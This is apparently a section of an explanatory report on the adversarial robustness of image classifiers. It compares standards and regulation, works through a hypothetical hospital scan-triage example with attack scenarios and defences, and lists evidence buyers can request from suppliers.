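The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. The first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways of assessing robustness. The second part, from 2023, gives a method for using formal proofs, for example to check that a network's answer stays the same throughout a specified region around an input.

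This is more precise than Article 15, but the assessor still has to choose the region of inputs to assess. A proof that covers slight changes in brightness is of little use against adversarial stickers. Following the series also doesn't bring the presumption of conformity, because the series is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

| Text | Status | Threat model | Required measure of robustness |
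|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Final, voluntary | Describes many, prescribes none | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, applies from 2027 and 2028 | Names adversarial examples only | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | Published, voluntary | Left to the assessor | Several methods, no pass mark |

A deployer who writes "compliant with Article 15" or "assessed under ISO/IEC 24029" into a contract still has to specify what the system must withstand.

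### A hospital that refers uncertain scans

A hypothetical example shows how these questions fit together. A hospital's classifier checks 10,000 scans a year for a certain disease and would get 400 wrong on its own. The hospital accepts the 8,000 answers with the highest confidence and sends the other 2,000 scans to a doctor. Those 2,000 include 320 of the 400 mistakes, so only 80 get through if we assume, for simplicity, that the doctor is always right.

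On ordinary scans, the threshold is useful because it catches four fifths of the mistakes while the doctor reads only one fifth of the scans. Most of the mistakes it catches probably involve ambiguous cases or poor images. It can also catch a crude attack that stops as soon as the label changes, but it cannot catch the 80 mistakes that the model makes confidently.

Now suppose that an intruder controls the software that carries scans from the scanner to the classifier, and knows the model and the threshold. They could do several kinds of damage:

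| Situation | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Scans for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8,000 | 80 | 2,000 |
| Confident wrong answers on 50 clear scans | 8,000 | 130 | 2,000 |
| High confidence on every doubtful scan | 10,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Low confidence on every clear scan | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

In the third row, every label stays the same and the model's accuracy is still 96%, but five times as many mistakes reach patients. In the last row, none of the model's mistakes reach patients, but at five minutes a scan the doctor has 667 extra hours of work, and urgent cases wait in the queue. An attacker could also cause either effect on a smaller scale, or only for particular patients.

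A more robust classifier would make all of this harder, though it would probably make more mistakes on ordinary scans. A certificate could limit how far small perturbations move the result, but the intruder in this example could replace a scan entirely, so the hospital should also consider measures outside the model.

The scanner can attach a digital signature to each file, and the classifier can reject any file whose signature does not match. This stops the intruder from altering scans between the scanner and the classifier, however small the change, and does not depend on recognising an attack. It does not help if the intruder controls the scanner, or if someone alters what is being scanned.

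A hospital can slow a black-box attacker by limiting queries. An attacker who needs 1,000 queries but may submit only 20 scans a day would take 50 days, which gives the hospital time to notice. Hiding the confidence score makes each query less informative. Neither measure stops an attacker who builds the attack on a substitute model and submits it once.

**Human review.** A doctor can read a random 5% of the accepted scans, preferably without first seeing the model's answer. If 50 scans were attacked, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one. Recognising the attack is harder, because the sample of 400 would contain about four wrong answers in an ordinary year and six or seven in the year of the attack, a difference that could easily be chance. Each attacked scan also has a 95% chance of not being reviewed.

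**Monitoring.** The share of scans that go to the doctor would drop from 20% to zero in the third row and rise to 100% in the last, so a daily count would reveal both. It would not reveal the 50 confident errors, because they leave the count unchanged. Later test results and diagnoses might, but only after some patients had gone untreated, so this kind of monitoring does more to limit how long an attack lasts than to stop it from succeeding. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, using an extension of Kurt Gödel's logic, which it presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

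The hospital could also limit the model to setting the order in which a doctor reads the scans. An attack could then delay a diagnosis but could not prevent the doctor from seeing the scan. This would remove most of the attacker's power, but the doctor would also lose most of the time the model saves.

### Evidence to ask for

Someone who buys or deploys a classifier can ask the supplier for evidence, including the results of an adaptive test of the whole system. That test deserves the most weight because many published defences looked strong until someone ran one.

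- A written threat model. It should state who might alter the inputs, what they know, which changes they can make, and which outcomes count as harm.
- Clean accuracy on data from the deployer's own site, next to that of the best ordinary model, so that the cost of robustness is visible.
- Accuracy under attack at several budgets, and under simple changes such as cropping, blurring and, where relevant, printed stickers.
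- An adaptive attack on the classifier, the uncertainty score and the threshold together, by people who did not build them. The supplier should provide the code and the saved adversarial examples.
- The error rate among accepted answers and the share of inputs referred to a person, both with and without an attack. These figures should use the threshold that will apply in practice.
- Separate results for attacks that raise confidence and attacks that lower it, including those that leave the label unchanged.
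- For any certificate, the distance and radius it covers, the share of inputs on which the answer is both certified and correct, and whether the guarantee holds for each input or only on average.
- Tests of the exact version in use. Vassilev and colleagues warn that storing a model's numbers at lower precision, a common way to run it on small devices, can make it less robust.
- A plan for operation that covers query limits, records of inputs, random review, and who may switch the system off. It should also say which changes to the model or its surroundings require new tests.
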